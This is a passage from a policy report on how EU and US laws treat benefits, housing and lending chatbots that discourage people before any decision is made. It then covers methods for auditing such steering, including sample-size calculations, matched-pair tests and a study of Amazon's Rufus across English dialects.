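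A general-purpose chatbot could also fall within the rules because of how its supplier describes it. If the supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the sales materials promoted them. An agency that turned a general chatbot into an eligibility checker could take on the supplier's legal duties itself.

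The same chatbot could fall outside this part of the list if a charity ran it on its own initiative, because the charity wouldn't be acting on behalf of a public authority. A tool like the one in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment would probably fall outside it too, if European nonprofits used it independently to advise their clients.

### Exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act can exempt a system on the high-risk list if it performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task, improves work that a human has finished, or checks past decisions for unusual patterns. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or behaviour. A chatbot that predicted from Denise's records whether she would keep a job could therefore not be exempt.

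The supplier decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption, under the supervision of national authorities. The European Commission says suppliers must read the exemptions narrowly, because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting documents into fixed folders is a narrow procedural task, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" isn't, because the label could affect what a worker reads. Giving a caseworker general references to the law can count as a preparatory task, but recommending an outcome in a particular case can't.

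The draft applies this distinction to chatbots for benefits staff. A chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age can be exempt if the caseworker has to review the information. One that answers legal questions about that applicant's eligibility is high-risk, because its answers influence the decision.

Some of the exempt tasks could still change who gets a benefit. The Commission suggests that software that spots incomplete visa applications, so that staff can return them, may be doing a narrow procedural task. Suppose a benefits agency used similar software on 1,000 applications and returned 200 of them. If 30% of those applicants never resubmitted, 60 people would drop out without a decision on their eligibility.

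Returning a form quickly can also help, since an applicant may prefer correcting a mistake now to being refused a month later. But the Commission treats software that flags possible fraud or mistakes in benefits applications as high-risk, partly because a flag can cause delay. A returned form can cause delay too, so before calling the task procedural, it would be reasonable to ask for evidence of how many applicants drop out.

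Summaries raise a similar problem. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, provided the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports. The exemption assumes that the caseworker will notice what the summary leaves out. The UK Home Office gives the same assurance about its asylum summaries, some of which failed the department's own checks.

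Under the draft, if several AI components together influence a decision about someone, suppliers must assess them as one system, even if each would be exempt on its own. A chatbot that collected Denise's housing costs and passed them to software that estimated her benefit could therefore be part of a high-risk system. But the rule applies only when the components influence an individual decision, so it doesn't help when there is no application.

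### When do the EU rules start?

The high-risk rules for public benefits apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards suppliers need weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

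Public agencies may have even longer to bring older systems into compliance. The European Commission says suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 if the systems were in use before the cut-off date, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules sooner.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. However, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, expects the guidelines to influence how national authorities read the rules. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. If that version included an example of a chatbot for applicants, the example would be useful to agencies even without legal force.

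The gap could also close without a new law. The Commission must review the high-risk list every year, and it can add uses that meet the Act's conditions. It has reason to be cautious because it wants to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems. Covering every chatbot that mentions benefits could discourage agencies from offering one, including to people who can't get through on the phone.

### Colorado's "materially influence" test

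Colorado passed one of the broader US laws in May 2026, replacing an earlier act on high-risk AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The technology must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or classifying people. Consequential decisions include those about access to "essential government services and public benefits".

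If the chatbot told a worker that Denise was probably over the income limit, and this changed the worker's decision, the law could apply. In the test case, the chatbot's answer isn't a factor in any worker's decision, because Denise doesn't submit an application for a worker to approve or refuse.

But the definition of a consequential decision also includes an "action" that relates to someone's access to a benefit. Denise's lawyer could argue that keeping her away from a human is such an action. The agency would reply that the law excludes routine processes, including "administrative routing" and "customer service triage".

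The exclusion can be read in two ways. It covers low-stakes or routine processes "that do not materially influence" eligibility or access, and gives triage as an example. The agency could argue that triage is always excluded. Denise's lawyer could argue that triage is excluded only when it doesn't materially influence access, so the exclusion wouldn't cover a chatbot that stops people from applying. The second reading fits the wording better, but the lawyer would still have to show that the chatbot's output was a factor in a decision or action about Denise.

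Another exclusion may help the agency more. It covers technology that answers questions or gives recommendations in ordinary language, provided that nobody intends, advertises or sets it up for use in consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibits people from using its content in them. An agency could meet both conditions by keeping the chatbot's answers out of workers' files. This would protect applicants from a worker who trusted a bad answer, but not people who trusted one themselves and never applied.

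It is also unclear whether the law binds the agency itself. Its duties apply to "a person doing business in Colorado" that uses the technology. The list of covered decisions includes public benefits, which suggests that lawmakers had government services in mind, but the definition doesn't mention state agencies. The law would more clearly apply to a private company that supplied the system.

Even if the law applied, its main protections would come too late for Denise. An organisation must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, but the detailed explanation is due within 30 days of an adverse decision. The right to request human review also depends on such a decision. Organisations must keep records for at least three years from the date of a decision, so they might not have to keep a record of a conversation that never led to one.

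Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the organisation generally gets 60 days to fix it, though not necessarily if the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the work in the 2026–27 financial year. With so little money, the attorney general may have trouble investigating chatbots that produce no refusals to examine.

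The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, and may also give examples to clarify what "materially influence" means. One example about a chatbot that stops callers from reaching staff would settle much of the uncertainty.

### California's "substantially replace" test

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from January 2027, but their test is narrower. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They generally don't cover technology if a person understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

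A lender's software could meet Colorado's test but not California's. Suppose it ranks loan applications, and a loan officer reads every file but often follows the ranking. The ranking materially influences the decision, so Colorado's law could apply. If the officer's review is genuine, the software hasn't substantially replaced a human under California's test.

The benefits chatbot fails California's test because workers make every decision without it. The rules also apply only to businesses, not government agencies, and don't cover decisions about public benefits. A bank's chatbot could similarly discourage people from applying for loans. The bank would be a business and lending would be a covered decision, but the chatbot still wouldn't have replaced the loan officer.

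### The federal test for high-impact AI

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI systems and assess their likely effects. A system is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on their access to important services.

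The memorandum is for federal agencies, so it doesn't directly govern a chatbot that a state runs for SNAP. The Social Security phone agent is a better test. If it gives a caller general information, its answer isn't the basis for the agency's later decision on a claim. But according to the lawyer Kristen Dama, it ended some of her clients' calls after classifying their questions as answered. In those cases, the AI's classification was apparently the main reason for an action, ending the call.

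It is harder to say whether ending a call has a significant effect. Someone who wanted a local office's address can easily call back, but someone trying to meet an appeal deadline might lose money. An agency that looked at each call separately could conclude the effects were minor, even if the same mistake affected thousands of people. It would make more sense to consider how often the agent cuts off people who still need help and what happens to them afterwards.

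### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits of software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. The law covers only software that produces something like a score, a classification or a recommendation. It therefore excludes benefits chatbots, as well as careers chatbots that only answer questions.

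The audits compare how different groups fare under the tool. Galdón-Clavell points out that they don't cover the rest of the hiring process. They would therefore miss people who gave up before the software assessed them, like the applicants in Avery and colleagues' experiment who never finished their recorded interviews.

Even for the tools the law covers, employers have published few audits. In 2024 research cited by Galdón-Clavell, Wright and colleagues found that about 20 of 391 employers (5%) had posted one. Of the audits they found, 96% reported ratios that passed the usual test.

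The 5% isn't necessarily a compliance rate, because an employer that doesn't use this kind of software has nothing to post. The 96% is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with poor results have a reason to stop using the tool or not publish the audit. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools fail. If 19 employers with good results post them and one with a bad result does, 95% of the published audits will show a pass.

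An audit law for benefits chatbots could run into the same problem if it let agencies decide whether it covered their systems. Requiring agencies to list every chatbot publicly, with a reason for any exemption, would at least show which agencies had exempted theirs.

### The test case under each law

The answers below are for a chatbot that gives incomplete answers and rarely transfers anyone, while humans decide every application without using its output.

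| Law | What brings a system under it | Does it cover the chatbot? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, which can include a score that someone else relies on heavily | Probably not | Fairly certain, though a court could treat a refused transfer as a decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI intended to evaluate eligibility for public benefits, or to grant or withdraw them | Probably not if it gives only general information; plausibly if it assesses the user's eligibility | Uncertain, because the draft guidelines give no example of a benefits chatbot for applicants |
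| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Output that materially influences a consequential decision | Probably not | Moderately certain, but the triage exclusion is ambiguous and new rules could clarify the test |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making by a business | No | Very certain, because humans decide and the rules don't apply to government agencies |
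| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a federal decision or action with a significant effect | Not if a state runs it; possibly if a federal agency does and it cuts callers off | Very certain for a state agency, uncertain for a federal one |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Software output that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion | No | Very certain, because the law covers only employment |

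## Which legal rules apply to the conversation itself?

US laws on housing, credit and jobs restrict what an organisation may tell people before they apply, whether the words come from a chatbot or a person. These laws ban discrimination on listed grounds such as race and sex, so they don't help someone who gets the same bad service as everyone else. California has passed a law against bad service itself, and New York City has proposed a rule, but both target private businesses, not benefits offices.

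### What a landlord's chatbot may say

Suppose Denise asks a leasing chatbot about an apartment for herself and her two children, and it replies that the building suits adults better. The Fair Housing Act protects families with children, except in some housing for older people. It bans any statement about a rental that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" on a protected ground. Courts generally ask how an ordinary reader would understand the words, so Denise wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude her.

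The Act also bans refusing to rent a home, or otherwise making it unavailable, because of a protected trait. That could cover a chatbot that books viewings for white people but keeps asking Black people for more details. A plaintiff needs more than one transcript to prove this, because they have to compare how the chatbot treated different people.

Testers can make that comparison. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a company that had falsely told her it had no apartments, even though she never intended to rent one. *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), advice to landlords from the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that anyone can question a chatbot remotely, repeatedly and anonymously, and keep a word-for-word record. The firm warns that landlords remain responsible for what a supplier's chatbot tells people. A chatbot may help one person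 more than another just because they phrased a question differently, and the firm thinks such differences could affect whether someone has a discrimination claim.

The Harbor Group case illustrated that the federal Act doesn't protect voucher holders as such, but Illinois has banned discrimination by source of income since 2023. Under such a state law, a chatbot's reply that the landlord doesn't take vouchers is strong evidence by itself. Under the federal Act, the plaintiff also needs figures on who holds vouchers and must show that the policy caused a racial disparity. The landlord can then try to justify the policy.

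Claims about unintended effects have lost much of their federal support. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and in January 2026 the US housing department proposed deleting its own rules on them. Tenants and nonprofits can still sue, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows such claims. But without a federal investigation, they may have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves.

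### Discouraging someone from applying for credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination against people who apply for credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, has also long banned statements that would discourage a reasonable person, because of a protected trait, from applying. Its official examples include telling a retired person not to bother applying and using an interview script that discourages applications. A badly designed chatbot contains something close to such a script.

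The Act's protected grounds include receiving public assistance. If Denise told a bank's chatbot that she gets SNAP and it replied that the bank rarely lends to people on benefits, she could have a claim without ever applying.

A case against Townstone Financial, a small Chicago mortgage company, tested whether the ban on discouragement was valid. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued in 2020, alleging that remarks on the company's radio show and podcast would discourage Black people from seeking loans. A district court dismissed the case in 2023 because the Act refers to "applicants", and people who were discouraged from applying never became applicants.

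The Seventh Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling in 2024. It pointed out that Congress had let regulators write rules to prevent evasion of the Act, and a lender could easily evade it by discouraging people from applying. Another part of the Act refers to lenders "discouraging or denying" applications. The court didn't decide whether Townstone's remarks had discouraged anyone.

Townstone settled for $105,000 in late 2024. In March 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB asked the court to cancel the settlement and return the money, arguing that it should never have brought the case. The judge refused in June, so the appeal ruling remained in place.

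In November 2025 the CFPB proposed narrowing the rule. The ban would cover only statements that a lender knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. The proposal would also end liability under Regulation B for unintended effects. Denise would still have a good claim over the reply about people on benefits, but a much weaker one if the chatbot had instead given vague answers that happened to put off people on benefits more than others. Anyone relying on the older wording should first check the regulation's current text.

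### People who never applied

Two 1977 Supreme Court employment rulings dealt with records that omit people who were discouraged from applying. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, Alabama had refused Dianne Rawlinson a job as a prison guard because she weighed less than the 120-pound minimum. Together, the state's height and weight minimums excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men.

Alabama objected that these figures were national and not drawn from its own applicants. The Court replied that the applicants might not represent everyone who could have applied, because people who knew they were too small might not have tried. In the general population, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's was about 0.6. If everyone below the minimums had stayed away, all the applicants would have passed and their ratio would have been 1.0. The Court accepted the national figures and held that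 Alabama hadn't justified the minimums.

*Teamsters v. United States* involved a trucking company with 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The Supreme Court held that people who never applied for these jobs could get relief if the company's discrimination had deterred them. It compared such discrimination to a "Whites Only" sign on a hiring office, which harms more people than the few who ignore it and go in.

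But each person had to prove that they would have applied without the discrimination, and the Court acknowledged that this would often be hard. A chatbot's log could make this easier. A record that someone asked how to apply, received a discriminatory answer and left is better evidence than a memory of a job they didn't apply for years ago.

Both rulings interpret employment law, so they don't automatically apply to benefits. *Dothard* still supports the statistical point that applicants alone can be the wrong group to count. *Teamsters* is less useful for cases of careless service, because it requires proof of discrimination before anyone gets relief.

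### California's 15-minute rule

California's AB 1609 applies even if a company treats all its customers the same. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026 (Lee, *Customer Service Wait Times*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). When a customer asks for a human, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must try to connect them within 15 minutes or offer a set time within the next business day.

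The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) gives more detail on the bill as it stood in late June, and press accounts of the signed law match its main terms:

- The company must offer a clear way to request a human wherever it provides customer service, at least during business hours.
- After a customer reaches a human, the company must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.
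- Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can sue.
- The exemptions cover credit reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about care and payment, lines for staff or suppliers, and phone services that already follow state service rules.

A company can defend itself by showing that it used commercially reasonable standards designed to meet the limits, so a prosecutor has to prove more than one long wait. The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If every failed request counts, 1,000 of them could cost a company almost $10 million, but if a badly run phone line counts as one violation, the maximum for a first violation is trivial for a company this large.

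The law may do little for people who aren't yet customers. The June text includes help for "prospective" customers in customer service, but defines a customer as a California resident "as determined by their account address". Someone asking a bank about a first loan may have no account. A court could still read the law to cover that person, since the mention of prospective customers would otherwise mean little.

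The 15-minute limit is also longer than many people would wait. The committee cites a survey of 594 consumers, described in Forbes by a representative of the company that ran it. 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. People may behave differently when they badly need help, but a company could meet the deadline and still lose many callers.

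The bill originally set a five-minute limit, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), its author. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called that too rigid. In June a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) still objected to "arbitrary time clocks" and wanted the law to recognise that companies can provide human help by chat or email as well as phone. The objection to a fixed limit is reasonable, because a company could meet the limit by rushing calls. The option to book an appointment reduces the pressure to rush, and it might suit someone like Denise better than waiting on hold during her break.

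Suppliers are already adapting. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Companies therefore don't pay for the AI's failures, but Zendesk earns nothing from a conversation that its AI passes to a human.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a broader rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rule would cover any company doing business in the city that uses technology for all or "substantially all" of a customer service conversation. The city calls the rule the first of its kind in the country, although Newsom had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier.

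The proposal has no revenue threshold, according to Sundaram, and it covers old phone menus as well as AI. Companies would have to tell people at the start that they are dealing with an automated system. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary by the consultant Markus Brinsa, companies would also break the rule if they promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to useless menus or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers.

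If a company offered no route to a human, the city would presume a violation unless the company proved otherwise. The route could be one step, such as pressing 0, that puts the caller in a queue with an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback with a stated timeframe. The presumption makes a missing route easy to prove, since an inspector only has to call, but it helps less when a route exists and leads to a slow queue.

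At least once a year, companies would also have to count how many conversations the system resolved without passing anyone to a human, and how many came from people who had used it in the previous 72 hours. The first count is close to a containment rate, and the second helps show whether the system solved people's problems. Suppose two companies each handle 1,000 conversations and report resolving 800 without a human. If 300 of the first company's conversations came from recent users, compared with 50 of the second's, the first company probably solved fewer problems.

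These counts would still miss people who gave up for good. They could also make a service look worse than it is, because people may come back with a new question. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the logs would show whether a person reached a human, joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether anyone then fixed the problem.

Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The department set a public hearing for 19 November, and Commissioner Samuel Levine said the start date would depend on how many comments arrived. Companies would then get a transition period. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained money and staff under Levine.

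### What about public agencies?

AB 1609 covers a "large private business", so a county benefits office doesn't have to connect anyone within 15 minutes. Hiring a large company to run the office's phone line might not change that. The June text limits "services" to those that customers pay for, and people applying for benefits pay the company nothing.

New York's proposal relies on the city's Consumer Protection Law and is written for businesses, so it probably doesn't cover the city's own services either. Government chatbots can make similar mistakes. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that New York City's official chatbot for business owners had wrongly said that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers.

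Agencies have other duties, but these are narrower or harder to enforce. The due process claims in the Missouri phone line case, for example, depended on a refusal, which someone who never applied would not have received.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bars agencies that receive federal money from discriminating by race. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over unintended effects. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed its own rules against such effects, which weakened the other way of challenging them.

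A legislature could extend a time limit like California's to public agencies. Fines would be a poor way to enforce it because they would take money from the service that needs more staff. Barring the agency from refusing applicants it had failed to answer, as the Missouri injunction did before the appeal, would protect them more directly.

### Bad words are easier to prove than bad service

The reply about a building that suits adults could break the law by itself. Its meaning is clear, and the landlord can't easily dispute an exact transcript of what the chatbot wrote. Slow service is harder to challenge under discrimination law, but a fixed time limit provides a standard to measure it against. If someone asked for a human at 2.05 and reached one at 2.50, the two timestamps prove the delay, although a California company could still argue that it made a good-faith effort.

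Vague service is the hardest to prove. Suppose a leasing chatbot offers a viewing to 80% of white people and 74% of Black people who ask about an apartment. The ratio of the two rates is 0.925, which passes the usual 0.80 test, and each reply looks harmless on its own. A tester would need roughly 770 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The tester would then have to show either that race explained the gap, or that a specific feature of the chatbot caused it and the landlord couldn't justify that feature.

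If a benefits chatbot instantly told Denise that "eligibility depends on many factors", the answer would be true, and everyone else might get the same one. It wouldn't break any of the discrimination laws, and the time limits wouldn't apply to the agency. Her best argument would be that the SNAP office has a duty to encourage people who call or visit to file that day, but a court would have to agree that this duty covers a typed question.

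## How can an auditor detect steering before the decision?

If a benefits chatbot tells everyone that eligibility "depends on many factors", an auditor has to find out whether eligible people stop applying after such answers, and whether some groups stop more often than others. Reading one reply can't show this harm. Auditors need several methods because each misses something another can catch. The table lists them in the order an auditor would normally use them.

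| Method | What it can show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Map the route | Where people can stop | The service itself and its logs |
| Compare reach rates | Which groups get to a decision less often | Case records and an estimate of who is eligible |
| Hold-out group or staggered launch | Whether the front end caused a change | Control over who gets the new service |
| Matched-pair tests | Whether a chatbot treats two kinds of user differently | The access any user has |
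| Follow-up | Whether the people who left would have qualified | Contact details and staff who can check eligibility |

### Map every point where a person can stop

Behavioural scientists call excessive or unjustified friction "sludge". In *Sludge Audits*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that companies and public bodies regularly check their services for it. According to the OECD paper *Fixing frictions*, 16 governments ran such audits in a joint programme with the Australian state of New South Wales.

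Under the method in the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, auditors estimate how long a process takes and what that time costs customers and the government, then rate each step against set criteria. In the OECD's *Behavioural science spotting the sludge*, a French government team reports that breaking a procedure into single actions helped it measure how complex the procedure was. Outsiders can also do audits, as when *Dark patterns and sludge audits* examined 14 large online services.

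A map of the intended route isn't enough to find steering, because the auditor also needs to know where people leave it. Denise could drop out at several points:

- The chatbot gives her a vague answer, and she closes it.
- She asks for a person, and the phone system ends the call.
- She starts the form but stops when it asks for a lease.
- She files, then misses the interview or the deadline for documents.

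At each point, the auditor should count how many people arrived, how many continued within 30 days by any route, and how many left no further trace. Someone who leaves the chat may phone instead, and an auditor who counted each channel separately would record that person as lost from the chat and new on the phone.

Counts from a single channel can make a tool look more or less helpful than it is. North Carolina's unemployment agency reported fewer calls to staff after it introduced an online tool for checking claims. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, point out that the state had also introduced an automated phone menu, so some callers may have given up. They also describe the opposite case, in which 15,000 people have questions each month but only 10,000 call. A chatbot could help the other 5,000 without reducing calls, and a manager who wanted fewer calls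 would think it had failed.

The map shows where people stop but not whether they should have continued. It also begins with the first recorded contact, so it misses anyone who never found the website.

### Estimate who is eligible, then compare reach rates

Multiplying the reach rate by the approval rate gives the share of eligible people who benefit. Calculating the reach rate requires a count of eligible people, which no agency's own files contain. The result depends heavily on which population is counted. According to survey figures that Ho and colleagues cite, about a quarter of unemployed Americans applied for unemployment insurance in 2022 and about half of those applicants received it, so roughly one unemployed person in eight got benefits. They also cite research that puts take-up among eligible people at around 77%. That research covers earlier years, but the main reason for the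 gap is that many unemployed people don't qualify.

An auditor can estimate the eligible population by applying the programme's rules to each household in a survey that records income, family size and rent. However, these surveys contain few people from small groups, which makes the estimates for those groups imprecise. Suppose a survey includes 400 people from group B, and 20% of them appear eligible. If the group has 50,000 people, the estimate is 10,000 eligible people, but sampling error alone makes anything from about 8,000 to 12,000 plausible. If 5,000 eligible people from the group reached a decision, the reach rate is between about 42% and 62%. If group A's rate is 60%, group B could be far behind or level.

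Administrative records avoid this sampling error. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, for example, used Medicaid records to find older Pennsylvanians who probably qualified for SNAP. But such records leave out people who aren't in any programme, who may well be the people friction affected most. An auditor who can use both sources should calculate the rate from each and report the range.

The count of people who reached a decision should include only eligible people, so the auditor has to check a sample of refusals to see who would have qualified. The auditor should also count procedural denials separately. A household that missed its interview because nobody answered the phone has a formal decision on file. If the auditor counts that household as having reached a decision, the reach rate won't fall when the phone line fails.

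This comparison can reveal problems that approval rates can't, such as Barcelona's records including no one over 55, but it can't show that the front end caused them.

### Measure the cause with a hold-out group

To find the cause, the agency can randomly assign people to the new service or to a hold-out group on the old one, then compare the share of each group that completes an application. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, whether or not they used the chatbot. Counting only people who reached the form would leave out those the chatbot had already discouraged from applying.

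Suppose 70% of people complete an application under the old service, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a fall to 65%. Two conventions determine how many people the test needs. A 5% significance level means that if the chatbot had no effect, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the fall were real, the test would detect it 80% of the time. The usual formula is:

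people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. With rates of 0.70 and 0.65, this gives 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 people in each group, and detecting a smaller difference would take far more.

| Fall in completed applications | People needed in each group |
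|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% to 68% | 8,400 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,000 |

The last row is a realistic case. If a chatbot lowers completion by five points among the people who use it, but only a fifth of those offered it do so, the average fall among everyone offered it is one point. Use was that low in the hospital trial in Sichuan. A small pilot can easily miss real harm. With 500 people in each group, a test would miss even an average fall of five points about 60% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the chatbot is harmless.

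Comparing effects between groups requires even more people. Suppose the chatbot causes a five-point fall among older people and no change among younger ones. To detect that difference, the auditor would need about 2,700 people in each of four combinations (older and younger, with and without the chatbot), or nearly 11,000 in total.

When an agency can't assign individuals to a service, it can launch the service at different offices on different dates, ideally in random order. An auditor can compare offices that already have it with offices still waiting for it. Wu and Meyer could estimate the damage in Indiana because the state had automated its counties in stages. If everyone gets a service at once, as in Virginia, an auditor has to compare people who should gain a lot from it with people who should gain little.

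Offices add a complication, because people at the same office share its staff and its local economy and so tend to have similar outcomes. The auditor has to multiply the sample size by:

1 + (people per office − 1) × share of the variation that lies between offices

With 200 people per office and 1% of the variation due to differences between offices, the multiplier is about 3. The simple comparison of 70% with 65% then needs about 4,100 people on each side, or 21 offices with the chatbot and 21 without.

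Random assignment doesn't protect the comparison if the new service also affects people on the old one. If a chatbot takes simple questions off the phone line, the hold-out group gets through faster too, and the comparison understates the benefit. It is more worrying if the agency cuts phone staff because it has a chatbot, since the hold-out group then gets worse service than before and the chatbot looks better than it is. The hospital trial included an extra set of doctors, whose patients never had the chatbot, to check for such effects. A benefits agency could similarly keep a few offices, with their own phone lines, entirely on the old service.

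### Test the chatbot with matched pairs

Outsiders rarely have a hold-out group, but they can run matched-pair tests on a public chatbot, for example with prompts that differ only in the user's age. These tests work best with an outcome that two people would score the same way, such as whether the chatbot told the user to apply.

Suppose an auditor runs 100 conversations for each of two profiles. The chatbot tells the first profile to apply in 92 of them and the second in 78. The gap is 14 points, and if every run is independent, the 95% interval is:

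14 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100) × 100 ≈ 14 ± 10

The true gap is therefore probably between 4 and 24 points. The ratio of the two rates is 0.85, which would pass the usual 0.80 test. But the second profile did not receive the advice in 22 conversations, nearly three times as many as the first profile's 8. An auditor should report both comparisons.

The interval depends heavily on the runs being independent, and often they won't be. Suppose the 100 conversations were ten questions, each asked ten times. On eight questions the two profiles did equally well. On the other two, the chatbot always told the first profile to apply, but told the second to apply only three times in ten. The totals are still 92 and 78. But if the auditor calculates the gap for each question and treats the ten gaps as the observations, the interval runs from about −7 to 35 points. The test can no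 longer establish a gap across questions in general. It has still found two questions on which the chatbot does much worse for one kind of user, which is probably more useful to whoever has to fix the chatbot.

An auditor needs to repeat each question because many chatbots generate answers partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gives every user the right link 80% of the time. If an auditor asks a question once for each of two profiles, the results will differ 32% of the time by chance, so a single pair of screenshots is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Answers can also vary with phrasing, so the two scripts should match except for the trait being tested.

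Test questions are also artificial. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), once checked its phone line with something like mystery shoppers, but Daw and colleagues note that their questions hadn't come from real callers. Test calls are more convincing when they measure something that doesn't depend on the question. Senator Warren's office phoned Social Security every hour and found that only half the calls reached a person. A system may also behave differently with testers than with real users.

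### Does Amazon's chatbot understand every dialect?

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes one of the more careful tests of this kind, which examined whether Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, works equally well for people who write in different English dialects.

Harvey and colleagues began with questions that Amazon had published as examples of what shoppers ask. They used a program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical features that linguists have documented, to rewrite the questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and they kept the standard American version too. They then made each version progressively less formal by removing the capitals, then removing the punctuation, and finally adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination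 of dialect and style. The researchers typed the prompts into the Amazon app by hand and cleared the chat history each time. Rufus gave consistent answers when they repeated a prompt, so they asked each one only once.

Rufus gave more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. It also gave more unsure responses, such as requests for more details, to prompts in Indian or Singaporean English. Typos made the problem worse.

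Much of the trouble came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus answered questions about a specific product incorrectly 6% of the time when they included the verb (6 of 108 prompts) and 69% of the time when the same questions left it out (25 of 36), because it then searched for other products instead of answering. A benefits chatbot with this weakness might show someone a list of programmes when they had asked about the one they needed.

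Each original question had 24 versions, so those 144 prompts probably came from about six questions. The 69% figure is good evidence of a fault, but a sample this small doesn't reliably show how often the fault would affect other questions.

Harvey and colleagues caution that a program wrote the dialect prompts, so their results show how Rufus responds to certain kinds of text, not how it treats Black or Singaporean customers. Some of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the standard ones, which could hide a real difference. Some Appalachian prompts no longer meant the same thing as the originals, so the researchers had to replace them.

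Using real people's writing can cause other problems. Harvey and colleagues looked at a dataset of tweets in African American English that online workers had "translated" into standard English. The workers also often removed swear words and made the tweets more formal. An auditor who used these pairs would be testing for politeness and dialect at once.

### When a copy stands in for the live chatbot

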